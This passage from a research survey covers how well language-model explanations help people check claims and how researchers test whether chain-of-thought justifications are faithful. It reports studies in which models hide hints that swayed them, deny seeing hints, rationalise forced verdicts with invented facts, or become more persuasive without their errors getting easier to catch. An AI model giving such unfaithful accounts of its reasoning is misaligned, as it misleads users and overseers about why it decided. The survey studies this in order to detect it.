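Si and colleagues tested whether explanations help people judge whether claims are true. They recruited 80 crowdworkers, 16 for each of five conditions, and gave each person 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a dataset whose writers had tried to fool other people, and checking each claim required at least two sentences from Wikipedia.

GPT-3.5's explanations gave the right answer for 78% of the claims. The table groups the claims by whether GPT-3.5's answer was right, even for readers who never saw that answer.

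| What readers saw | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | – |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Explanations for "true" and "false" | 73% | 56% | – |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Readers given the explanation were about as accurate across all claims (74%) as readers given the passages (73%), and took less than half the time. But when the explanation was wrong, they were less accurate than readers who had no help. Adding the passages to the explanation did not significantly improve accuracy on these claims. Showing arguments for both sides did, but it lowered accuracy on claims where the single explanation was right.

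When readers resisted a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself (40.7% of cases). A system that makes every justification agree with its verdict would remove this warning sign without making the verdict more accurate.

In a larger experiment, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 people in the United States (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, 2023). One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks by humans, some also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and some could choose whether to open ChatGPT's fact-checks.

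The outcome was discernment, the share of true headlines a person believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points when people had to see them, though this could be due to chance, and had almost no effect when people could choose whether to see them.

ChatGPT's failure to help is surprising because it correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines. It did much worse on the true headlines, labelling three as true, four as false and thirteen as unsure. Belief in the four true headlines it labelled false fell by 12.8 points. Human fact-checks had helped mainly by raising belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT rarely confirmed.

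Belief in false headlines also rose by 9.1 points when ChatGPT said it was unsure, though this estimate rests on only two headlines. If the effect is real, abstaining can mislead readers even when it is the honest response. DeVerna and colleagues caution against extending their results to other models and prompts.

Guo and colleagues found a benefit from a newer model, GPT-4o, in a study of 48 people with different levels of education. Undergraduates judging claims from before GPT-4o's training cut-off were 71.7% accurate alone, 82.3% with web search, 84.7% with GPT-4o and 86.7% with GPT-4o and search results. Guo and colleagues write that GPT-4o consistently helped more than web search, but search did better in two of their eight comparisons. With 48 people spread over four education levels and four conditions, each group had about three members, so small differences between groups are weak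 evidence. They don't report how accurate people were when GPT-4o was wrong, which is when Si and colleagues found the harm.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these experiments, gave 208 people eight claims with verdicts from Qwen2.5-14B, half of them wrong. One group saw explanations of the verdict, another saw explanations of the model's uncertainty, and a control group saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Everyone could open two evidence documents on the same screen, which made evidence easier to reach than in the earlier experiments. Participants then chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research.

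| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used the verdict. People with an explanation were less likely to open all the evidence, perhaps because they found what they needed in the explanation. But an explanation that misreports the evidence is most dangerous to readers who don't open that evidence.

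These results look better than Si and colleagues' partly because the task was different. Participants could choose "do more research", a safe answer that the earlier study did not offer. In the later study, the researchers also edited the explanations for consistency and told participants to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable. Neither study compared a faithful explanation with an unfaithful one, so they don't show whether faithfulness matters to readers.

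### What professional fact-checkers ask for

In the earlier interview study, *Show Me the Work*, Warren and colleagues spoke to ten professional fact-checkers in June and July 2024. The fact-checkers' most common requirement was that a reader be able to repeat the check. An automated system would therefore need to give its sources, its search terms and its reasons for choosing each source. In the Orwell case, the justification would need to support "Orwell never won" with a link to the list of laureates and a note that the system had searched the list for his name.

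They also wanted a tool's workings explained in terms of their own job. One said she had been given a 20-page academic paper about deep learning as an explanation, which journalists would not understand. She would rather have read that the tool had searched a year of someone's tweets and narrowed them down by certain keywords. Seven of the ten wanted to know where a tool came from, particularly what data its developers had trained it on, so they could judge where it was likely to fail.

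Certainty scores left participants with unanswered questions. One asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another wanted to know the reason for the doubt, for example that a key report came from a scientist with a record of retracted papers. The form of a good explanation depended on the verdict. Participants explained where the error came from when a claim was false, and supplied the missing context when it was misleading. When a claim was unverifiable, some published all the available evidence and let readers decide.

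Fact-checkers' articles don't record everything they did. Participants described research as chaotic and the published explanation as a clear path through it. A good human fact-check may therefore not be fully faithful by the strict definition either, but it is still useful because readers can follow the links and reach the verdict themselves. A model's trace with sources could let them do the same, whether or not the model relied on it. But repeating one check doesn't show how the system will treat the next claim, and several participants wanted explanations partly to decide when to rely on a tool.

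### Error verifiability

Si and colleagues' results suggest a direct test of a justification: whether it helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call this error verifiability. A rater, either a person or a model, judges whether an answer is correct, once from the answer alone and once with the justification. (In practice, different raters may do the two parts.) The measure sorts answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the judgement without the justification was right. It then averages the accuracy with the justification over the groups:

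*v*_bal = ¼ (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄),

where each *v* is the share of correct judgements in one group. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a reader believes everything it writes. The reader's plain accuracy is 90%, but *v*_bal is only 0.5, because the reader scores 1 in both groups of right answers and 0 in both groups of wrong ones.

In a test with competition mathematics, 19 students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. The difference is four judgements out of about 150 in each condition, so the test shows neither clear harm nor benefit from justifications. Three small commercial models were the raters in the main experiments. Zhu and colleagues describe the models' agreement with the students as high, but the score was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

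Those experiments covered mathematics and factual questions, not claim verification. Training that made models much more accurate left *v*_bal roughly unchanged. For one 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu3.1, training on human preferences made wrong answers harder to catch. Among the wrong answers that raters had accepted without a justification, the share they caught after seeing one fell from 72% to 60%.

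Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to have lower *v*_bal. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models become more persuasive as they improve, without their errors becoming easier to detect. The pattern may instead arise because the questions a strong model still gets wrong are harder for anyone to judge, and sorting answers into only two levels of difficulty may not remove that effect.

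Changing the style of the justification did not help consistently, and neither did making it sound less certain when the model's confidence was low. Two methods that added information did better. For mathematics, a model compared the justification with other attempts at the same question and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised *v*_bal by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, the researchers split the justification into atomic claims, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check each one, and inserted warnings where it found errors, which raised *v*_bal by 0.03 to 0.09.

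The second method resembles a sub-claim pipeline, except that it splits the justification instead of the original claim. Its warnings help readers reject wrong answers, but they come from a model that had no part in producing those answers. The warnings can therefore make a justification more useful for catching errors without making it more faithful.

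## How to test whether a justification is faithful

A faithfulness test changes something, such as the claim, the evidence or the written reasoning, and checks whether the verdict responds as the justification implies. If a model writes that it rejected the Orwell claim because Ivo Andrić won the 1961 prize, its verdict should depend on the date.

Researchers often assume that a model's stated reasoning is faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. In 21.7% of them, a central method or safety claim relied on that reasoning being a true account of the model's computation.

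Barez and colleagues say that a faithful justification must meet several requirements. Changing a step should be able to change the verdict, the verdict should result from the stated reasoning rather than something else, and that reasoning should include every important cause. They also ask for sound steps, but concede that a model can report bad reasoning faithfully. No single test covers all of these requirements.

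### Shortening the reasoning

When a model reasons before its verdict, a researcher can cut the reasoning short and ask for the verdict early. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a 175-billion-parameter model at Anthropic. They sampled 100 pieces of reasoning per question, cut each one after every sentence, and recorded how often the early answer matched the final one. Their score is the area over the resulting curve:

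AOC = Σₙ *w*ₙ (1 − *A*ₙ),

where *A*ₙ is the area under the curve of matching answers for reasoning with *n* sentences, and *w*ₙ is the share of samples with that length.

Suppose the reasoning about the Orwell claim names the author, dates the Wall, notes that Orwell never won, and concludes that the claim is false. If the model answers "refuted" before the first sentence and never changes its answer, the score is 0. If it switches to "refuted" only after the third sentence, the score is about 0.6.

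The table shows five of the eight multiple-choice tasks. The second score comes from a test that inserts an error.

| Task | AOC, shortened | AOC, error inserted | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
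| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning mattered least when the model could answer without it. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. A capable model is therefore least likely to need its reasoning on a well-known claim, like the one about Orwell. Accuracy is a poor guide to how much the reasoning matters, since on LogiQA the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy.

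A low score shows that the text made little difference to the verdict. It doesn't show that the text is false, because a model could work through Orwell's record internally and then write it out correctly. A high score shows that the verdict depends on the text, but the text may still leave out other causes of the verdict.

Lanham and colleagues tested two other possible causes of the accuracy gain from written reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no gain, so the benefit didn't come simply from the extra computation that longer text allows. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged, so the useful information was probably not encoded in the particular wording.

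These tests work only on text that precedes the verdict. Shortening a justification that the model wrote afterwards cannot change anything.

### Inserting an error

A researcher can also change one step to something false, such as "Orwell won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1961", and let the model continue from there. If the verdict becomes "supported", the model is using the text. In Lanham and colleagues' experiments, this test ranked the tasks in almost the same order as shortening the reasoning did.

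The two tests can disagree, though. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran similar tests on five small models and four yes/no tasks. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 model-task combinations. But on a task about spotting anachronisms, replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers. The models seldom needed their reasoning for that task, yet they followed it when it was wrong. So if inserting an error changes a verdict, that shows the text can affect the verdict, but not that the original text did.

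Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, add a requirement that the output hang together. They compare a normal output *o* with an output *o*′ that the model produces after someone has planted flawed reasoning at the start of its thinking. The model counts as faithful on a problem if

RF = χ(*o*) × χ(*o*′) × κ(*o*, *o*′) = 1.

Here χ is 1 if the reasoning, explanation and answer all support the same conclusion, or if the text states why the conclusion changed. The term κ is 1 if the planted text changes the conclusion of either the model's reasoning or its answer. Han and colleagues count only cases where the planted text opposes the model's original conclusion, because an unchanged answer would otherwise be uninformative.

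They tested 12 open reasoning models on 7,186 problems, using flawed reasoning written by OpenAI's o3. Of the results, 50.3% were faithful. Qwen3-32B did best at 73.3% and Magistral-Small worst at 26.1%. Average faithfulness ranged from 24% for writing code to 70% for legal questions, and was 58% for claims about scientific tables. Accuracy had no clear relationship with faithfulness once they controlled for the model and the task.

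Most failures were inconsistencies in what the model wrote after the planted text. In the Orwell case, a model might accept the planted statement that he won in 1961, reason from it, and then answer "refuted" without explaining the change.

Training seems to affect the score. Adding reinforcement learning after ordinary fine-tuning lowered it from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Han and colleagues suggest that the usual rewards favour correct answers and tidy formatting, whether or not the answer follows from the reasoning.

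Under this formula, a model fails if it points out the planted error, explains it and returns to its original verdict, because neither conclusion has changed and κ is 0. Most readers would want a fact-checker to behave this way. Han and colleagues report that missing influence was a less common cause of failure than inconsistency, but the 49.7% failure rate still shouldn't be read as the share of justifications that mislead.

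### Adding a hint

Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether models mention an influence they would have reason to leave out. In one experiment, the researchers reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, but their reasoning never mentioned it. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36% when the bias favoured wrong answers, and the models wrote detailed arguments for those answers.

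Later versions put an answer directly into the prompt. For the Orwell claim, the hint could be "A Stanford professor thinks this claim is supported." The test counts only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted verdict:

acknowledgement rate = switches where the reasoning mentions the hint / all switches.

Anthropic used hints of this kind in its 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) marked the right answers to some easy questions with a black square, then put a square beside a possibly wrong answer to the next question. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched to the marked answer, it mentioned the square 3% of the time, the highest rate among models without special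 training in reasoning. The reasoning models mentioned it more often, at 17% for Qwen, 25% for DeepSeek and 35% for Gemini. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes follow-up work in which models wrote that they saw no hint, although the hint had affected their answers.

Failing this test is more serious than failing the shortening test, because the researcher knows one cause of the verdict and the justification omits it. Passing shows only that the model mentioned this hint.

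Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. When they tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the hint test labelled at least 80% of the answer switches unfaithful in every setting. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so some of the reasoning affected the answer even though it never mentioned the hint.

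They also sampled many outputs per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* would mention the hint:

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where *n* is the number of outputs that switched, *c* is the number of those that mentioned the hint, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. With black squares or a hint hidden in metadata, extra samples hardly helped.

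This is a lenient standard. A model that mentions the hint in only one output out of eight would score about 0.88 at *k* = 16, but a reader normally sees only one justification. The results show that the model can sometimes report the hint, but a justification that omits it is still inadequate for someone who needs to know that a professor's opinion decided the verdict.

### Editing the input

Hints are artificial, so another family of tests changes the claim or its evidence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, define the influence of part *j* of an input *x* as

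Δⱼ = P(*M*(*x* with part *j* changed) ≠ *M*(*x*)),

the probability that changing the part changes the answer of model *M*. The model also reports how important each part was, as a number *p*ⱼ from 0 to 1. With *m* parts, the score for the report is

1 − (1/*m*) Σ (*p*ⱼ − *D*ⱼ)²,

where *D*ⱼ is the measured share of changed answers. If removing the list of laureates never changes the verdict but the model rates its importance at 0.9, that part alone contributes an error of 0.81.

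Measurements from a few edits are imprecise. Zhang and colleagues use three edits per part by default, which gives a standard error of up to 0.29. They also show that if a tester mainly checks the parts a model calls important, the model can avoid penalties by calling nothing important. Checking some parts regardless of what the model reports removes that advantage.

An unchanged answer may also mean that the evidence is redundant, a problem that DecomposeRL's necessity reward shares. If a system has both the list of laureates and the page on the 1961 prize, each has an influence of zero, so a justification that cites one of them looks unfaithful even if the system used it. Removing both together would show whether the verdict depends on at least one. But testing every combination of ten passages takes 1,024 versions of the input, and the verdict may still not change if the model learned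 in training that Orwell never won.

Some edits expose a contradiction without requiring a measure of influence. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) separately asked models questions like "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes answered "yes" to both and gave a coherent argument each time. A fact-checking version could ask whether Andrić won his prize before Sholokhov, then whether Sholokhov won before Andrić. If a model systematically answers "yes" to both questions in such pairs, something other than the dates in its arguments is influencing the answers.

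The model can also supply the edit. For example, it can mark the words that mattered to its answer, and a researcher can then remove them and ask again. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) checked three kinds of explanation for this self-consistency and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the dataset. Prose explanations are harder to check this way because they don't specify an exact edit.

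### Comparing causes with mentions

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, compare what influences a model's answers with what its explanations mention. They work with concepts, such as a candidate's age or a patient's symptoms, because explanations usually refer to these rather than to single words. A helper model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question and writes versions that change or remove one at a time. The method then has three parts:

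1. The causal effect of a concept *C* is the average change in the distribution of answers:

   CE(*x*, *C*) = average over edits *x*′ of Σ_y P(*y* | *x*′) ln [P(*y* | *x*′) / P(*y* | *x*)].

The sum runs over the possible answers *y*. It is 0 if an edit leaves their probabilities unchanged and grows the more the edit changes them.
2. The explanation-implied effect, EE(*x*, *C*), is the share of explanations that present *C* as a reason, averaged over the original question and its edited versions.
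3. The faithfulness score is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts. It ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose a model checks only whether the author ever won a literature prize and returns "refuted" for the Orwell claim 95% of the time. A researcher makes three edits, one per concept, and counts the reasons given in the justifications.

| Concept | Edit | "Refuted" after the edit | CE | EE |
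|---|---|---|---|---|
| The novel | *And Quiet Flows the Don* | 20% | 1.91 | 0.30 |
| The year | The year of the first Moon landing | 90% | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| The prize | The Nobel Peace Prize | 95% | 0.00 | 0.60 |

For the first row, CE is 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.95) + 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.05) = 1.91. The novel has by far the largest effect, but the justifications mostly cite the year, so the correlation is −0.86. If they cited the novel 90% of the time and the year 30%, the correlation would be +0.86.

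The choice of edit matters as much as the formula. A model that checked everything correctly would still refute the claim after all three edits, since Sholokhov won in 1965. Every effect would then be about zero, so there would be nothing to correlate. To change that model's verdict, the researcher would have to substitute a novel by Andrić, such as *The Bridge on the Drina*, which would make the claim true.

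Matton and colleagues sampled 50 answers per version for 30 questions from each of two datasets. The brackets in the table give 90% intervals.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

Matton and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 gave more faithful explanations than the two more advanced models, but the intervals overlap too much to settle the ranking. The results for single concepts are more informative. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked who was incompetent. GPT-4o almost always chose "undetermined". Its explanations always referred to the men's tasks, which had an effect of 0.03 on its answers, and never cited their wealth as a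 reason, although wealth had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the information about wealth from the question, GPT-4o often chose one of the men. They attribute this to safety training that discourages answers about social groups. A fact-checking model could similarly abstain because a topic is sensitive but cite insufficient evidence in its explanation.

The overall score can hide such an omission. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question, even though wealth had an effect of 0.28 and only 2% of explanations mentioned it.

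### Predicting the model's next verdict

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that many earlier tests are becoming less useful. Hint-based tests work only when a model follows the hint, which newer models do less often, and tests that insert random words produce inputs that nobody would write. They instead test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do with a similar input.

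The observer, itself a language model, sees a question and the tested model's answer. It then predicts the answer to a related question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an observer's accuracy in predicting the model's answers rises from 80% to 86%, the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is 0.06/0.20 = 30%. Suppose a model checks only whether an author ever won the prize. The justification "Orwell never won the prize" could help an observer predict the model's mistake about Sholokhov, but the sentence about Andrić would not.

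Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most pairs came from real records about patients, employees and other people, and differed in at most two features. Explanations helped observers predict every model's answers, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. But 5% to 15% of explanations left all five observers with the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the groups, it chose to swerve into the men.

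An explanation can help an observer predict a model's answers simply by describing the task well, even if it reveals nothing particular to that model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues substituted explanations from other models that had given the same answer. These still produced gains of 28.0% to 33.2%, compared with 30.2% to 35.9% for the models' own explanations. The models' own explanations were better in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is reasonable evidence that a model's explanations contain some information about its own decisions that other models' explanations lack, though most of their predictive value doesn't depend on that information.

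Mayne and colleagues also note that the score is an average and can't guarantee that any particular explanation is reliable. Their main tests used yes/no predictions from structured records, which are much simpler than multi-hop claims.

### Reading the verdict before the reasoning

All these tests work from what a model writes. With access to its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, a researcher can check whether they already point to a verdict before the reasoning starts. Cox and colleagues collected activations at the last token before the reasoning and built a simple detector, called a probe, from the averages for each final answer:

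*w* = μ_yes − μ_no.

For a new question with activation *x*, the probe's score is the cosine of the angle between *x* and *w*. A higher score predicts "yes".

The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B (guessing would give an AUC of 0.5).

| Task | Probe's AUC | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.999 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
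| Plausible sports statements | 0.956 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Logical deduction | 0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

Predicting the answer early was harder where the reasoning helped more. But an answer that a probe can predict early may still depend on the reasoning. On the sports task, the probe predicted Gemma's final answers very well, yet replacing the reasoning with dots changed 52% of a sample of its correct answers. The activations may have contained a strong initial leaning toward an answer, which the model still needed its reasoning to confirm.

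To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the activations while the model was writing:

*x*′ = *x* + α*w*,

where α sets the strength and direction of the push. This changed answers more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction. Some of the resulting texts invented facts to fit the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated the facts correctly and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. With the Orwell claim, a model pushed towards "supported" might write that he won in 1961, or write that he never won and accept the claim anyway.

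These texts show that a model can rationalise an answer forced on it, but not how often it does so unprompted. Cox and colleagues also kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so they may partly have changed the choice of answer word itself. The five main models had only 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. A probe predicted a separate reasoning model's answers with some success, but pushing rarely changed them.

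Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure a model's initial preference without a probe. They take its probabilities for the *n* possible answers before any reasoning and calculate

*H* = −(1/ln *n*) Σ *P*ᵢ ln *P*ᵢ.

An *H* near 0 means the model strongly prefers one answer, and an *H* of 1 means it has no preference. If a model gives "refuted" 95% and "supported" 5%, *H* is 0.29. Mistral-7B rarely changed a strongly preferred answer after reasoning, even when that answer was wrong, and it also gave fewer reasons for rejecting the alternatives. An initial preference can therefore shape the reasoning as well as the verdict. Such reasoning could pass the shortening test, because it affects the answer, and still be an argument for a conclusion the model already favoured.

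### What comparing outputs can establish

Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to see the model's real reasoning. The same limit applies to every test that compares only outputs. These tests measure whether the model's answers and explanations are consistent with each other under certain changes. A clear inconsistency still counts against a justification. If changing the date doesn't change the verdict, for example, the verdict cannot have depended on the date. Passing is weaker evidence, because a model could be consistent for reasons missing from its explanation.

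*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that even the inconsistencies are hard to interpret. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and removing a comma can change its verdict. An edited text may look so odd that the model refuses to answer. The model may also ignore the edited evidence and rely on what it learned in training.

Some of these problems have practical remedies. Matton and colleagues sampled each answer many times, and Mayne and colleagues avoided strange inputs by using real records. A researcher can also measure the effect of harmless changes. If rewording a passage changes 8% of verdicts and deleting it changes 10%, the researcher learns very little from the deletion. Reliance on memory is harder to rule out for a famous case like Orwell's, but it is also a finding, because a justification that attributes the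 verdict to the evidence is misleading if the verdict would have been the same without that evidence.

Herrewijnen and colleagues' larger proposal is to judge explanations by actionability, meaning whether they help people make decisions, as well as by faithfulness. Their paper is an opinion piece without experiments of its own. They write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. But they also suggest treating explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, whose value doesn't lie in revealing how the model decided.

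Those two positions fit different uses. An editor can check an argument against its cited sources without knowing how the model decided. But a developer who wants to know why the system accepted a false claim about Sholokhov needs a faithful account, because an unfaithful one could lead them to fix the wrong step.

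## What faithfulness tests show in fact-checking

Researchers have run only a few faithfulness tests on claims paired with evidence. The most direct, from March 2026, used an unusual kind of language model that can reach a verdict before writing its justification, even when the justification appears first in the text.

### A verdict that settles early

Most language models write from left to right, so each word can depend only on the words before it. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blank positions and fills them in gradually, in any order. At each step it estimates how likely every word *w* is at every blank position *i*, then fills in the likeliest one:

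argmax over *i*, *w* of P(*x*ᵢ = *w* | *q*, *F*),

where *q* is the prompt and *F* the words already in place.

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) tested LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on claims from AVeriTeC's development set. The prompt included the dataset's own evidence, so LLaDA didn't have to search for it. The model chose between "supported" and "refuted" and had 64 tokens for its whole answer, about 48 of them for the justification.

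When the prompt asked for the justification first, LLaDA still filled in the verdict within the first few steps. The output reads as an argument leading to a conclusion, but the model wrote the conclusion before most of the argument. This order doesn't by itself make the justification unfaithful, since a model can settle on a verdict first and still give its real reason afterwards. Devasier did not test whether the stated reasons matched the real ones.

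The next experiment kept the verdict's position blank until LLaDA had filled in a set share of the text.

| Share of text written before the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2% |
| 25% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 79.2% |
| 75% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 71.9% |

The first quarter made no difference to accuracy, probably because it is mostly formatting, but accuracy fell steadily after that. LLaDA's leading candidate for the verdict was often correct at first and then changed as the justification grew, which Devasier calls "refinement drift".

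The early verdict and the later drift come from the same calculation. LLaDA's estimate for the verdict depends on *F*, which grows with every step. Suppose the model gives "refuted" a probability of 0.9 for the Orwell claim before writing any of the justification. Normally it fills in "refuted" almost at once, and later text can't change it. If the verdict position has to stay blank, the model recalculates the probability after each new word. A slip such as "Orwell won in 1961" might lower the probability to 0.4, which would make the final verdict "supported".

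The low scores are hard to interpret because most of the claims have the same label. The per-label accuracies that Devasier reports for a later test imply that about 71% of the claims are labelled "refuted", so a program that always answered "refuted" would do about as well as LLaDA after the longest delay. The model's reasoning may have led it to abandon correct verdicts, or it may have started to favour the more common label. Balanced accuracy would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper gives only plain accuracy for this experiment.

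### Forcing the verdict, then forcing the text

LLaDA can fill in blanks anywhere in a text, so a researcher can fix one part of its answer and have it generate the rest. Devasier did this in both directions.

In the first test, Devasier forced a wrong verdict and had LLaDA write the justification around it. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, then classified the results. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the forced verdict and supported the correct one. In the other 56%, LLaDA failed to correct the error. It made logical errors in 37% of all cases and invented facts in 13%, and the remaining 6% were classified as "other".

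One claim was that India's Jammu and Kashmir region had been removed from a United Nations list of unresolved disputes. According to the evidence, the region had never been on the Security Council's agenda. In justifying the forced verdict "supported", LLaDA treated "never on the agenda" as proof of removal.

This doesn't show how often LLaDA rationalises verdicts it reaches on its own, and the answers that Cox and colleagues forced on their models have the same limitation. To measure this rate, Devasier would have had to examine the justifications LLaDA gave with its ordinary mistakes.

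In the second test, Devasier fixed the justification and left only the verdict blank. LLaDA was 57.3% accurate with the corrupted justifications from the first test and 97.1% accurate with the justifications AVeriTeC's annotators wrote. Devasier concludes that the verdict depends strongly on the quality of the justification.

The dependence was lopsided, however. LLaDA was right about 73.4% of the refuted claims but only 17.2% of the supported ones, because it answered "refuted" most of the time regardless of the forced verdict. Devasier had masked words such as "true" and "supported" so that LLaDA couldn't simply copy the label. This removed most of the clear signals from arguments for a claim but left revealing words like "hoax" in arguments against one. The masking, rather than bad reasoning, may therefore explain some of the imbalance and some of the drop.

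A more basic problem is that the justifications in both conditions came from outside LLaDA's normal process. The test shows that a justification can influence the verdict if it is present before the verdict is generated. In an ordinary run, LLaDA fills in the verdict while most of the justification is still blank, so the missing words can't have caused it. A human-written justification also nearly states the verdict. Any competent reader could infer the label from "Orwell never won the Nobel Prize", even though the sentence doesn't include it. The 97.1% therefore mainly measures whether LLaDA can infer a verdict from a clear text.

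All these results come from single runs of one model, with very short justifications. Devasier also notes that the supplied evidence made the task easier, and that drift might not occur when each step depends on the one before. A multi-hop claim with unnamed bridge entities would be a good test of that.

### Verdict first or justification first

Devasier also tested two models that write from left to right.

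| Model | Verdict first | Justification first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, extended thinking on | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| LLaDA-8B | 86.2% | 89.0% |

Putting the justification first raised Llama's score by 2.8 points, or only about a dozen claims. Both of Llama's scores are also close to the score for always answering "refuted", so they are a poor basis for conclusions about reasoning.

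Qwen's result has a different problem. With extended thinking on, Qwen writes a long chain of thought before both the verdict and the justification, whichever the prompt requests first. Swapping their order therefore tests whether the short justification adds anything to the reasoning Qwen has already done, and apparently it doesn't.

*FaithLens* (2025), which covers the related task of checking claims against documents, similarly reports that requiring an explanation before the answer had little or no effect on the scores of the language models tested. But individual verdicts can change even when accuracy doesn't. If writing the explanation first corrected 30 verdicts and made 30 correct ones wrong, the score would stay the same. A count of changed verdicts would be more informative than the difference in accuracy.

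### Changing the evidence but not the claim

If a verdict depends on the evidence, replacing the evidence should change the verdict. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) tested this on FEVER in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, using two small models, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and a four-layer model they trained from scratch. Each input contained the evidence, then the claim, then the label.

They also trained a probe to predict the label from the model's activations, averaged over a chosen part of the text. They then kept the claim the same but replaced the evidence so that a different label was correct. The table gives the results for the model trained from scratch.

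| Text the probe covers | Accuracy | Follows the new evidence | Keeps the old label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence and claim | 99.0% | 97.2% | 1.4% |
| Claim only | 98.4% | 96.0% | 2.2% |
| Evidence only | 44.0% | 39.0% | 32.0% |

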